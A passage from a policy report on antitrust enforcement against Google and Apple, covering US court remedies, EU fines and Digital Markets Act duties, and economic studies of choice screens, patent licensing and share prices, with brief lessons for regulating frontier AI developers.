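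In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the findings that Apple was in contempt and had acted in bad faith. But it ruled that the complete ban on commissions was not a valid contempt sanction in that form, and told Gonzalez Rogers to work out what Apple may charge.

Apple (2026) responds with a serious legal argument in its petition to the Supreme Court. The original 75-word order did not mention commissions. Apple argues that Epic should have asked the judge to change the order, and that the courts instead punished Apple for violating its "spirit", which several other appeals courts would not allow. Apple also says it is entitled to payment for the technology developers use, even when the sale takes place elsewhere.

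The Supreme Court agreed on June 30, 2026 to decide whether a judge may hold a company in contempt for conduct that an order does not mention. The Court's record of the case, *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), lists oral argument for January 11, 2027. The federal government has formally supported neither side, but AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments* (2026) reports that its brief shares Apple's objection to contempt findings based on the "spirit" of an order. If Apple wins, judges and agencies will have to foresee each way around an order and prohibit it in advance. That is hard with any company that has many engineers and lawyers, and harder when the product is as new as a frontier model. If Apple loses, companies will be less certain about what they may do. Even if Apple wins the argument about commissions, it might still have been in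 contempt, because the Ninth Circuit found that two of its restrictions on links violated the literal terms of the order.

The federal government's own case against Apple is at a much earlier stage. The Justice Department and a group of states sued in March 2024, accusing Apple of illegally protecting the iPhone from competition by limiting how other companies' apps, watches and payment services work with it. In June 2025, a judge refused to dismiss the case. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, which covered Brinkema's ruling, listed the Apple trial among those still to come.

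### AT&T and Microsoft

American courts have overseen the breakup of a technology monopoly before. The Justice Department sued the telephone company AT&T in November 1974. In January 1982, during the trial, AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, and the separation took effect on January 1, 1984. The case shows that the US government can split one of the largest companies in the country if it persists through several presidencies. AT&T also had reasons to settle, since it kept its long-distance business and gained the freedom to enter the computer industry, which an earlier settlement had denied it.

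The government sued Microsoft in May 1998, and a judge ordered the company split in two in June 2000. A year later the D.C. Circuit agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in operating systems but reversed the breakup, partly because the judge had never held a proper hearing on remedies. By then George W. Bush had become president. His Justice Department had the same legal authority as the previous administration's but was less willing to use it, and it settled for rules on Microsoft's conduct instead of seeking a breakup again.

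The 2001 Microsoft decision still shapes what judges are willing to do. Mehta relied on it both to find Google's contracts illegal and to require strong proof of causation before ordering a sale. He found the link between Google's conduct and its monopoly stronger than the one courts had accepted for conduct remedies against Microsoft, but too weak to justify ordering the sale of Chrome.

| Case | Suit | Liability | Remedy | Breakup |
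|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | November 1974 | Settled before a ruling | January 1984, after 9 years | Yes, by agreement |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | April 2000 | Final decree in November 2002, after 4½ years | Ordered in 2000, reversed in 2001 |
| Google search | October 2020 | August 2024 | December 2025, after 5 years; appeals pending | Refused |
| Google ad tech | January 2023 | April 2025 | September 2026, after more than 3½ years | Refused |
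| Epic v. Apple | August 2020 | September 2021 | January 2024, after almost 3½ years; contempt in April 2025 | Not requested |
| US v. Apple | March 2024 | Awaiting trial | None yet | Undecided |

In November 2025 the government also lost its case against Meta over the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC has appealed, as Law360 reports in *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*. Federal agencies have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up a large technology company, including their attempts to make Google sell Chrome and its advertising business.

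### The cases under the five tests

The first court order after Epic's victory clearly failed to restrain Apple, which announced that it had complied while making the new option worthless to developers. The contempt ruling succeeded, and Apple quickly changed its rules. The second order was more precise, and Apple risked a greater penalty by evading it, so the result fits the deterrence theory better than the idea that rich companies ignore courts.

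It is too early to judge for Google, and the signs are mixed. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google accuses the government of demanding measures beyond Mehta's order. In the advertising case, the plaintiffs presented evidence that Google invented new ways to favour itself whenever it dropped an unpopular policy, and that it had violated remedies in other countries. Montoya thinks Brinkema gave this evidence too little weight. The Justice Department also cites Mehta's findings that Google destroyed employees' internal messages for years after it had a duty to preserve them. A safety investigation of an AI developer would depend on the same kind of internal records.

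Apple's original terms changed almost nothing for its customers. The Google orders are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on the market. Judge Mehta doubted that rules against exclusivity would be enough without data sharing.

All of these cases were slow, and the companies' tactics explain only part of the delay. In the search case, the parties spent about 20 months collecting evidence and waited another 15 for the trial. Mehta took about nine months after the trial to decide on liability. He issued the remedies opinion 13 months after that and the final judgment three months later. Brinkema's court was faster, taking 27 months from suit to liability ruling, so some of the waiting is avoidable. Apple gained far more time from appeals. The order against Apple took effect more than two years after it was issued, and then produced little for another 15 months.

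Neither Google order lasts more than six years, and Montoya expects that setting up the supervision in the advertising case will take about a year of that order's term. A sale would have had a more lasting effect, because Google could not have resumed its old conduct when the order expired.

The cases do very well on legality and review. Google and Apple had several chances to appeal, and judges publicly corrected the government and one another. Judge Mehta's opinions alone run to more than 500 pages.

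### Four explanations

Google says it dominates search because people prefer its search engine. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it told the D.C. Circuit, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). If the appeals judges agree that Google did not break the law, the search case will no longer be evidence that a state was too weak to stop an illegal monopoly. Mehta accepted that Google's quality was one reason distributors kept choosing it, but he also found that the contracts had helped to produce that quality by giving Google data that its rivals could not get. The Justice Department stresses that Google does not challenge many of his factual findings, which leaves Google with a mostly legal argument.

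Barry Lynn, who runs the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, accepts the liability rulings but calls the judges' remedies "cowardice" in an interview for *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup* (Hendrix, 2026). He still thinks the lawsuits themselves restrained Google, because years in court kept it from making a series of very disruptive acquisitions. This is plausible, since executives under investigation have reason to avoid new trouble, and it would mean that counting only final orders understates what enforcement achieves. But nobody can list the deals Google decided not to attempt, so the claim is hard to check. Google did agree in March 2025 to buy the security company Wiz for $32 billion, its largest acquisition ever, while both cases were in progress.

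Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton and used to enforce antitrust law, puts more of the blame on the government's preparation. In the same interview, he says that enforcers concentrated on proving liability and hoped that effective remedies would follow. When Google said that separating its advertising systems would be nearly impossible, the government lacked the engineers to give the judge a convincing alternative. Engineers could have pointed out that Google advertises its Gemini models as excellent at rewriting software. Lynn largely agrees, and adds that the change of administration in 2025 disrupted the Justice Department's work on remedies.

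Of the explanations that accept Google's guilt, Brinkema's decision best supports Kshirsagar's. She doubted that a sale was feasible and noted that there was no buyer, and better preparation could have addressed both problems. The explanation fits the search case less well, because Mehta refused the payment ban over its possible effects on other companies, and more engineers would not have changed that. If Kshirsagar is right, the problem is a lack of capacity, which a government can fix by hiring people and planning the remedy before the trial. This would be more expensive for frontier models, because the government would be competing with AI developers for the same engineers.

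Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argue that antitrust litigation itself is too slow. The dates support them. ChatGPT did not exist when the government sued Google in 2020, but by the time Mehta wrote his remedies opinion, AI developers had become Google's most important challengers, so he was designing rules for a different market from the one in the complaint. Better lawyers and braver judges would have improved the orders, but would perhaps have saved only a year or two. Their objection does not apply to rules set in advance, which the European Union has tried with both Google and Apple.

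## European rules and fines for Google and Apple

The European Commission opened its first antitrust investigation of Google in 2010. Since March 2024 it has also enforced the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules in advance. The record suggests that the Commission's orders and the threat of daily penalties changed Google's and Apple's behavior more than its fines did. Critics often cite the famously large fines as proof that a rich company can pay and carry on. The record also suggests that a company can respond to a rule by keeping a product out of Europe.

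### The fines

The Commission has fined Google a total of €11.2 billion, before appeals, in four antitrust cases. In the Shopping case, it found that Google put its own price-comparison service at the top of search results and pushed rivals down. In the Android case, Google required phone manufacturers to install its search app and Chrome browser before they could license certain other apps, according to Xinhua's *EU top court upholds 4.1-bln-euro antitrust fine against Google* (2026). The AdSense case concerned contracts that kept competitors' search advertisements off other companies' websites, and the ad tech case covered much the same conduct as the American case in Virginia.

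The Commission fined Apple in 2024 for stopping music services from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions. It fined Apple again in 2025 under the DMA, which protects all kinds of apps from such restrictions. The table compares each fine with the company's worldwide revenue that year, except for the 2026 fine, which it compares with 2025 revenue.

| Decision | Fine | Revenue | Time needed to earn it | Appeals |
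|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping, June 2017 | €2.42 billion ($2.7 billion) | $111 billion | 9 days | Google lost its final appeal in September 2024 |
| Google Android, July 2018 | €4.34 billion ($5.1 billion) | $137 billion | 14 days | Reduced to €4.125 billion in 2022; Google lost its final appeal in July 2026 |
| Google AdSense, March 2019 | €1.49 billion ($1.7 billion) | $162 billion | 4 days | General Court annulled the fine in September 2024 |
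| Apple music streaming, March 2024 | €1.8 billion ($2 billion) | $391 billion | 2 days | Apple appealed |
| Apple DMA, April 2025 | €500 million ($570 million) | $416 billion | 12 hours | Apple appealed in July 2025 |
| Google ad tech, September 2025 | €2.95 billion ($3.5 billion) | $403 billion | 3 days | Google said it would appeal |
| Google DMA, July 2026 | €890 million ($1.02 billion) | $403 billion | 22 hours | No ruling yet |

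Comparing the antitrust fines with worldwide revenue makes them look a little smaller than they are, because the Commission calculates them from the European sales that the conduct affected. The deterrence formula uses the profit from the conduct, which neither company publishes. Google's payments for search defaults give a rough idea of that profit. The Android restrictions helped Google get prominent placement on European phones, and the fine for them, the largest of all, equals about ten weeks of those payments worldwide.

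Google's appeals over Android ended eight years after the decision. It gained less from the delay than the formula implies, because a company that postpones paying an EU fine owes interest. Google also had to obey the order to stop while it appealed, since a court challenge does not suspend a Commission decision unless a judge agrees. It rewrote its European phone licences within months, began charging manufacturers for its apps, and later offered new users a choice of search engines.

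The AdSense case changed Google's conduct, even though the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, later annulled the fine. Google dropped the contracts in September 2016, two months after the Commission sent it formal charges and about two and a half years before the fine. The court annulled the fine because the Commission had not considered all the relevant circumstances when it assessed how long the contracts lasted.

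### How the Digital Markets Act works

Under the DMA, the Commission only has to show that a gatekeeper broke one of the duties listed in the law. A company normally qualifies as a gatekeeper if it has either a yearly turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU or a market value of at least €75 billion, and also runs a service, such as an app store or a search engine, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU.

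A company must report itself when it reaches these thresholds. Apple did so on July 3, 2023, according to the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court* (2026). The Commission designated Apple a gatekeeper on September 5, and the duties became binding on March 7, 2024. *EU General Court upholds Apple’s gatekeeper designation under Digital Markets Act*, published by JURIST, lists seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them, so the DMA reaches frontier AI mainly through Google and Meta.

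A gatekeeper must, among other things:

- let app developers tell users about cheaper offers elsewhere and let users buy there;
- rank its own services no more favourably than similar services from other companies;
- allow other app stores on its operating system;
- give competitors' products the same access to the system's features as its own products have, which lawyers call interoperability;
- ask for consent before it combines a person's data from different services.

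The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, or up to 20% if it repeats an offence. For Apple in 2025 the limit was about $39 billion, and the actual fine was 1.5% of that. The Commission must consider the gravity and length of the breach, and Apple had been subject to the duty for only 13 months.

A gatekeeper that ignores an order also risks periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. At the highest rate, Apple would have owed about $54 million a day, and eleven days would have cost as much as the fine. Because these penalties add up without limit until the company obeys, it can't plan for them as a business expense the way it can for a single fine.

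If a company commits three breaches in eight years, the Commission can open an investigation that may lead to a structural remedy or a temporary ban on acquisitions. Google has already committed two breaches. On July 23, 2026, the Commission fined it €460 million for favouring its own services in search and €430 million for restricting app developers in its Play Store. Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commission gave Google 60 days to end both practices.

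### One duty from start to finish

The duty to let developers point users to cheaper offers, known as the anti-steering rule, covers the same conduct as the order Epic Games won against Apple in California. In January 2024, two months before the duty became binding, Apple published its first European terms, which allowed other app stores and payment methods. Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) describes the accompanying fee of €0.50 for each user's first installation of an app in a year, charged once the app had passed a million installations. The developer of a free app with ten million users would have owed €4.5 million a year, even if the app sold nothing.

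The Commission opened an investigation into Apple in March 2024, less than three weeks after the duty took effect. The Commission objected that developers could not show prices from other shops inside their apps and that Apple's fees on sales through links were too high. Apple changed the terms that August, but the changes did not satisfy the Commission, which fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 and ordered it to remove the restrictions.

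Apple made the changes in late June 2025, shortly before daily penalties could have begun, and appealed in July. MacRumors' *Apple Challenges 'Unprecedented' €500M EU Fine Over App Store Steering Rules* quotes Apple as saying, "We implemented this to avoid punitive daily fines". Developers could now link freely to offers outside the App Store, but they faced three separate fees totalling at most 20% of a sale. Apple said that the Commission was dictating how it ran its store and had made the fees complicated by insisting on a cheaper tier with fewer services.

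Apple and the Commission settled most of their dispute in August 2026. Apple (2026) announced a single set of terms, in force since October 1, and said this resolved its disagreements with the Commission over business terms and alternative distribution. Apple now takes 26% of a purchase made through its own payment system, 20% if the app uses another payment system, and 15% if the customer follows a link and buys elsewhere. It takes 5% on apps from outside the App Store and no longer charges a fee for each installation.

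A developer who sells something for €10 inside an app keeps €7.40. If the customer buys through a link instead, the developer keeps €8.50, minus perhaps 30 or 40 cents for card processing. European developers therefore have a modest reason to use links. Under the American terms for which a judge later held Apple in contempt, links left developers slightly worse off than before.

Observers disagree about who gave way. Stanciuc (2026), in *Apple caves on EU App Store fees to end the DMA fight*, treats the new terms as a defeat for Apple. The head of Aptoide, a competing app store, called them one of the most significant changes since the DMA came into force. The software developer Michael Tsai thought the EU "got tricked or surrendered". Tsai (2026), in *New EU App Store Terms to Comply With DMA*, also quotes a critic who complains that nobody can yet offer an iPhone app without some contract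 with Apple. Apple still reviews every app, including those it does not sell. The Commission said in 2025 that developers should be able to steer customers "free of charge", and critics can fairly ask how a 15% commission fits with that. The Commission has answered that Apple may charge for initially bringing a developer the customer.

The European rules partly restrained Apple. It gave up terms it wanted to keep, but in several steps, each with new conditions that protected some of its income. The process took almost 31 months from the day the duty became binding. In the United States, Epic got a working link more than 43 months after its court order. Europe's rule, set in advance, was therefore faster, but still slow by the standards of AI development.

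### Apple's challenge to its designation

Apple also tried to escape some of these duties by asking the General Court to annul parts of its designation as a gatekeeper. The court rejected all of Apple's claims on July 8, 2026.

Apple argued that it ran five App Stores, one each for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Apple TV, and that only the iPhone store was large enough to fall under the DMA. The judges found that all five serve the same purpose of connecting developers with users. They did not consider Apple's complaint about its messaging service, iMessage, because the Commission had decided in 2024 not to impose any duties on it.

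Apple's broadest argument was that the interoperability duty violates its fundamental rights, including its right to property. The General Court did not rule on this argument. It held that Apple could not challenge the duty in this lawsuit because the designation is not based on the duty and does not apply it. Apple objected that it should not have to be found in breach of a rule before it could test whether the rule was lawful. Apple can still make its fundamental rights argument against decisions that apply the duty directly. PYMNTS's *EU Court Rejects Apple Challenge to Digital Markets Act Gatekeeper Status* (2026) reports Apple's view that the DMA "goes beyond what is lawful and proportionate".

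The duties had been in force for 28 months by the time of the judgment. Unlike in California, Apple had to comply while it waited, so the delay benefited it much less. It had to comply because EU decisions ordinarily apply during a lawsuit, and legislators could write the same rule into a law on AI models.

### Withholding the product

On June 8, 2026, Apple introduced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, and announced that iPhone and iPad owners in the EU would not get it. Apple cited the interoperability duty as the reason. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), the Commission's reading of the law would force it to give any competing assistant direct access to users' private data and control over their other apps from the day Siri AI became available. A competing assistant could then read messages, make purchases and open files. Apple also cited research in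 which attackers hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

Apple had designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could use the same features more safely. It proposed to launch Siri AI at once and phase in the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

The Commission described the same talks differently. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products". He said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, during which iPhone users would have had no equal alternative to Siri AI. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) quotes him as calling EU law "non-negotiable" and comparing the Commission to a police officer who would not excuse a driver from the speed limit.

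Both accounts may be accurate. An assistant that can act in every app is a security risk, especially if the user was tricked into installing it. Apple also has a commercial reason to delay competitors, as Battelle (2026) argues in *Who Should Govern Us, Apple or…The Government?*. An 18-month head start could decide which assistant most people get used to. Apple offers Siri AI in the EU on Macs and on its Vision Pro headset, whose operating systems the Commission has not designated. This supports Apple's claim that the DMA influenced the decision, but doesn't show whether Apple was more worried about security or competition.

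mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) suggests a third explanation: Siri AI may have been unfinished, since many languages were missing even from the test version, and the EU was convenient to blame. However, Aymeric's *Siri AI* (2026) reports that the assistant already answered in French on European Macs, which makes missing languages a poor explanation for France at least. The French site Tom's Guide relays a Bloomberg report that Apple deliberately used Siri AI's absence to pressure Brussels.

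The tone softened over the following months. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive at the time of the announcement, spoke with the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, on June 30. By October Apple described its work with the EU as constructive, though it kept a new home device, the HomeView, out of the EU, as Schwuchow (2026) reported in *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*. In early November mobiFlip relayed a journalist's impression that the prospects were better than Apple's public statements implied, and guessed at a launch in spring 2027.

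Meta, a frontier developer, has used the same tactic, with mixed results. In February 2021, when it was still called Facebook, it blocked news in Australia over a law that would make it pay publishers. It restored news within about a week, after the government agreed to amendments. It blocked news in Canada in 2023 over a similar law, and Canada did not back down. In 2024 it kept some of its new AI models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

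A company loses least by withholding a product when it can remove one feature and go on selling everything else. Apple's European division, which also covers India, the Middle East and Africa, brings in more than a quarter of its revenue, so leaving Europe entirely would cost it far more than Siri AI could earn there. An AI developer with a single main product would find it harder to withhold that product from a large market without hurting its own business. How much the public loses depends on the regulator's aim. Competition officials want more products on sale, so a missing assistant is a setback for them. Safety officials who consider a model dangerous may be satisfied if its developer releases it only in its home country, at least as long as the danger doesn't spread abroad.

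### Pressure from Washington

The US government has treated European enforcement as a trade dispute. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital taxes on American companies. Two months later the White House called the DMA fines on Apple and Meta "economic extortion". After the ad tech fine that September, Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, the usual first step towards retaliatory tariffs. In December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative named European companies it might restrict in return.

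This pressure probably delayed at least one decision. The Commission had planned to announce the ad tech fine at the start of September 2025, but its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly objected while a tariff agreement with Washington was still fragile. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. It also fined Google €890 million in July 2026, despite the prospect of new US tariffs (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026).

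Longer delays are harder to explain. The Commission opened its DMA investigations of Apple's and Google's rules for app developers on the same day in March 2024. It finished with Apple in 13 months, close to the law's 12-month target, but took 28 months with Google. Fear of tariffs may explain some of the difference, but Google was also offering changes during that time, and the Commission prefers compliance without a fine. The fines were far below the legal maximum, which might reflect caution towards Washington, but European fines on technology companies were also well below the maximum before Trump returned to office.

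There is good evidence that American pressure affected the timing of European decisions, but no evidence that it made the Commission drop a case. A firmer conclusion would require internal documents or a case that officials had prepared and then abandoned. The episode shows that a company can gain another government's support against its regulator. A European regulator that confronts an American AI developer may have to consider the effect on steel and car exports as well as the model itself.

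### A success and a failure

Europe's clearest success with Apple was getting it to change the iPhone's charging socket. In 2009 phone makers, including Apple, voluntarily agreed to adopt a common charger, but the agreement allowed adapters and Apple kept its own connector. In 2022 the EU passed a law that required USB-C sockets on all new phones sold from the end of 2024. Apple had argued that such a rule would hold back innovation, but it switched worldwide with the iPhone 15 in September 2023, more than a year early. Apple had already put USB-C in its laptops and most iPads and might eventually have changed the iPhone anyway, but the law set a binding deadline.

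The clearest failure is the Shopping case. In 2017 the Commission fined Google and ordered it to treat competing price-comparison services equally, but left it to Google to work out how. Google turned its shopping service into a separate unit that bid against competitors for places at the top of the page. Competitors complained that they were now paying Google for visibility. In July 2026, the Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) again found that Google ranks its own comparison-shopping service more favourably, along with its services for flights, trains and lodging. The DMA is a different law, and the Commission never formally ruled that Google had disobeyed the 2017 order, but price-comparison companies that had hoped for equal treatment had good reason to be disappointed.

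The difference is partly about money. Apple earned some licence fees from its proprietary connector, while the top of a search page is among the most valuable advertising space in the world. The connector rule was also easier for officials to check, because anyone can see whether a phone has the right socket, and a phone without one cannot legally be sold. "Equal treatment" in a search ranking depends on software that Google designs and constantly changes, so officials have to investigate each new version while Google earns money from it.

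Rules for AI developers also vary in how easy they are to check. California can easily check whether a company published its safety report by the day it released a model, as SB 53 requires. It is much harder to check whether the tests behind the report were good enough. A legislature that wants quick compliance will be tempted to require only what is easy to check, and a developer could then meet every deadline with reports from which officials learn very little.

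## Measured effects of enforcement against technology companies

A company can obey an order without its customers changing their behavior. Economists have tried to measure the effects of several interventions against technology companies, usually by comparing the people, countries or industries affected with similar ones that were not. Their results suggest that users rarely leave a dominant product when offered a choice, but often do when what comes preinstalled on their devices changes. Chinese technology companies obeyed within months of the government's crackdown, but investment in start-ups fell in the industries the crackdown affected most.

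### Paying people to try Bing

Judge Mehta ruled against Google partly because its default contracts kept users away from rivals. In an experiment that began in March 2024, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues tested how strongly defaults keep people on a search engine (*Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, 2026). They recruited Americans who used Chrome or Microsoft Edge on a desktop or laptop and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. Of the 1,461 people in the final sample, 96% did most of their searching on Google.

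The researchers assigned the Google users to four groups at random:

- The active-choice group said which search engine they wanted as their default and got instructions for setting it.
- The default-change group could earn $10 by switching to Bing for two days. Nobody reminded them to switch back.
- The switch-bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, after which the researchers asked them to choose again.
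- A small control group got instructions about bookmarks instead.

Only 1.2% of the active-choice group chose Bing, which supports Google's claim that people use its search engine because they prefer it. But of the people who switched to Bing for $10 and used it for two weeks, 33% then chose to keep it. They differed from the active-choice group mainly in having tried Bing. When the researchers later asked people in the switch-bonus group why they had stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected.

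The default-change group shows how often people leave a default setting alone. About 81% took the $10, and two months later those who had switched still did 46% of their searches on Bing. Some had come to like Bing, but 42% of those who stayed with it said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

Many users had only a weak preference for Google. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share of searches to 31%. Others had a strong preference, since about a quarter of searches still went to Google when the offer was $25.

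Allcott and colleagues used these results to simulate remedies in the American desktop search market. Their model includes only Google and Bing, and Bing starts with an 11% share.

| Simulated remedy | Gain in Bing's share | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Choice screen when people install Chrome | 1.3 points | Small benefit |
| Bing as the default in every browser | 39 points | Average loss worth $73 a year |
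| Bing as the default at first, then a choice screen | 15 points | Almost none |
| Google gives Bing its data on searches and clicks | Almost none | Almost none |

The last row suggests that Mehta's order may have little effect, because it relies heavily on data sharing. The researchers estimated that with Google's data, Bing users would click on a result in 24.8% of unfamiliar searches instead of 23.5%. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. Extra data also helps a search engine less when it already has a great deal, as Bing does, so a start-up or an AI company could gain more.

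The experiment left out phones, where most searches take place according to Kandula's *Competition by Design* (2026). The participants were also younger and better educated than American adults overall, and people who answer surveys for money may be unusually willing to change their habits for $10. Three of the five researchers used to work at Microsoft Research, and another has advised Google in litigation.

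### The same complaint in three places

Competition authorities have tried similar changes across whole countries. The European Union, Russia and Turkey punished Google for making Android phone manufacturers favour its search engine. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) measured what happened to Google's share of mobile searches.

The researchers used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in places without the intervention from the change in the place that had it. For example, Google's average share in Turkey fell from 96.8% in the 18 months before the Turkish intervention to 86.5% in the 18 months after, a drop of 10.3 percentage points. In the other European countries used for comparison, it rose by 0.4 points. The simple estimate of the effect is therefore a fall of 10.7 points. The full analysis also allows for lasting differences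 between countries and for changes common to all of them.

| Place | What Google had to change | Who was affected | Fine | Fall in Google's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Economic Area (EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway), 2020 | Show users a choice of search engines | Buyers of new Android devices | €4.1 billion after appeal | Less than 1 point |
| Russia, 2017 | Show a choice and drop exclusive terms | All Android users | €7 million | More than 10 points |
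| Turkey, 2019–20 | Let manufacturers choose the default | Buyers of new Android phones | €12.5 million | More than 10 points |

The case with the largest fine had the smallest effect, so differences in the orders and the markets must explain the results. Russian users of existing phones saw the screen for choosing a search engine after a software update, while Europeans saw it only when they set up a new device. The Russian screen also offered Yandex, a Russian search engine that already had about 31% of the country's mobile searches. In Europe, Google's rivals had tiny shares of searches, and at first they had to bid for a place on the screen. The three highest bidders in each country appeared beside Google and paid Google whenever a user picked them.

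A better-designed screen in Europe would have helped somewhat. In the 2023 version of their study, Decarolis and colleagues estimated that Google would have lost about 3 points among Android users if all of them had seen the screen, and a similar amount if the screen had always included Google's largest local rival. Both estimates are well below the Russian result, which suggests that a strong, familiar competitor mattered more than the screen's details.

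Turkey is the more surprising case because Yandex had less than 3% of mobile searches there beforehand and users never saw a choice screen. Instead, the Turkish authority banned Google from demanding exclusive placement or paying for it. Huawei, a popular phone brand in Turkey that was then under American export restrictions, made Yandex its default. Huawei's customers were in a similar position to the people who took $10 to switch to Bing and never switched back.

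Google resisted the Turkish order. The authority rejected its first revised contracts and began fining it 0.05% of its Turkish turnover for each day of delay. Reports then circulated that Google would stop licensing its apps for new phones in Turkey. In January 2020, about two months after the daily fines began, Google submitted contracts that the authority accepted. Turkey, a mid-sized country, had forced a change in Google's business that American judges later declined to order.

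The contracts may not fully explain the results. Google removed its shopping service from Turkey in a separate dispute, which made its search engine less useful there while Yandex was expanding. In Russia, national loyalty may have helped Yandex. Decarolis and colleagues looked for a rise in anti-American feeling that might explain the results, but found none that matched the dates. Still, each case covers only one country, so it is hard to rule out every local cause.

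Since March 2024 the Digital Markets Act has required choice screens on iPhones as well as Android phones, and for browsers as well as search engines. Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, compared EU countries with other rich countries and estimated that the law reduced Google's share of searches by 0.56 points and Chrome's share of browsing by 1.8 points. No competing browser gained as much as half a point. By the same method, the browser choice screen that the EU imposed on Microsoft in 2010 is estimated to have reduced Internet Explorer's share by about 2 points.

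These early estimates cover only about a year under the law, and many people had not yet bought a new phone. The largest changes came in June 2024, three months after the duty took effect, so something else may have contributed. Google and Apple may not have complied fully.

Vasquez Duque concludes that most people keep Google because they like it, and that choice screens are based on a poor theory of behaviour. Allcott and colleagues also expect choice screens to do little, but because people cannot choose well between a product they know and one they have never used. If the first view is right, changing the default mostly gives people something worse. If the second is right, regulators could reduce Google's share with little harm to users by having people use an alternative for a while and then choose. The experiment supports the second view for perhaps a third of those willing to try Bing,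 and the first view for most of the others.

### What happened after Bell gave away its patents

A remedy can also work in a market it was not designed for. In 1949 the US government sued AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of the country's telephones, to separate it from Western Electric, its equipment manufacturer. The Defense Department lobbied hard against the separation because it considered Bell vital to national defence. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, which let AT&T keep Western Electric. In return, Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

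The decree opened up 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents, including patents on the transistor. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) counted how often other companies' later patents cited them, and compared this with citations of similar patents that Bell did not own. Citations roughly show how much later inventors built on an earlier idea. The decree increased citations by 17% over the first five years. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, but about 6% among large, old companies.

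None of the increase came in telecommunications equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Bell's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so competitors could use Bell's inventions for free but had almost nobody to sell to. In other industries, Bell did not control the customers, and the decree barred it from competing. In the version published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues again found a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

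The decree did a great deal of good but failed at its original purpose. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, credited the lawsuit with allowing the commercial semiconductor industry to get started. AT&T kept its local telephone companies until the breakup of 1984.

The study covers one very unusual company. Bell Labs did so much basic research that 58% of Bell's patents were mainly useful outside telecommunications, and few companies today have so many inventions that they don't use themselves. Patent citations also miss inventions that nobody patented. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that sharing Google's data will be enough while Google can keep paying to reach customers. The Defense Department's role is also an early example of structural power, since Bell kept its factories partly because the military depended on it.

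### Share prices

Several researchers have used the stock market to judge enforcement. An event study estimates how a company's shares normally move with the market and treats the rest of the movement on the day of an announcement as the effect of the news:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Researchers use ordinary trading days to estimate how a share normally moves with the market. When the European Commission fined Google $2.7 billion in June 2017, Alphabet lost 1.1% of its value, or $8.5 billion, according to Fortune (2017). The Nasdaq index fell by 0.4% that day. If Alphabet normally moved exactly with the index, the abnormal return was about −0.7%, a loss of roughly $5.4 billion. This is more than the fine, and investors had already expected a fine of about $1 billion. They may have feared that the order to change shopping results would be costly or that more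 cases would follow. But a share can easily move by 0.7% without any news, so a single day's fall is weak evidence of the fine's effect.

Researchers combine many enforcement announcements to measure their effect on share prices. *The Wealth Effects of the Abuse of Dominance Enforcement* (Ocepek, 2026) compared the effects of surprise inspections, European Commission decisions and judgments of the two EU courts in 18 European cases from 1990 to 2014, excluding Google's. Only the Commission's decisions reduced share prices by a substantial and statistically significant amount. The fines seemed too small to deter companies effectively, and deterrence looked weaker in the more recent cases. Earlier studies of European cases disagree. One found a significant fall in share prices after 12 Commission decisions, but another found no significant fall after 18.

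Chou and Wang, in *The antitrust crackdown on big tech*, compared American, European and Chinese actions. The Chinese crackdown reduced returns substantially, while American and European enforcement had no significant effect, which they attribute to lengthy court reviews. Fines had the greatest effect of any measure, and Chou and Wang recommend that governments rely on them more.

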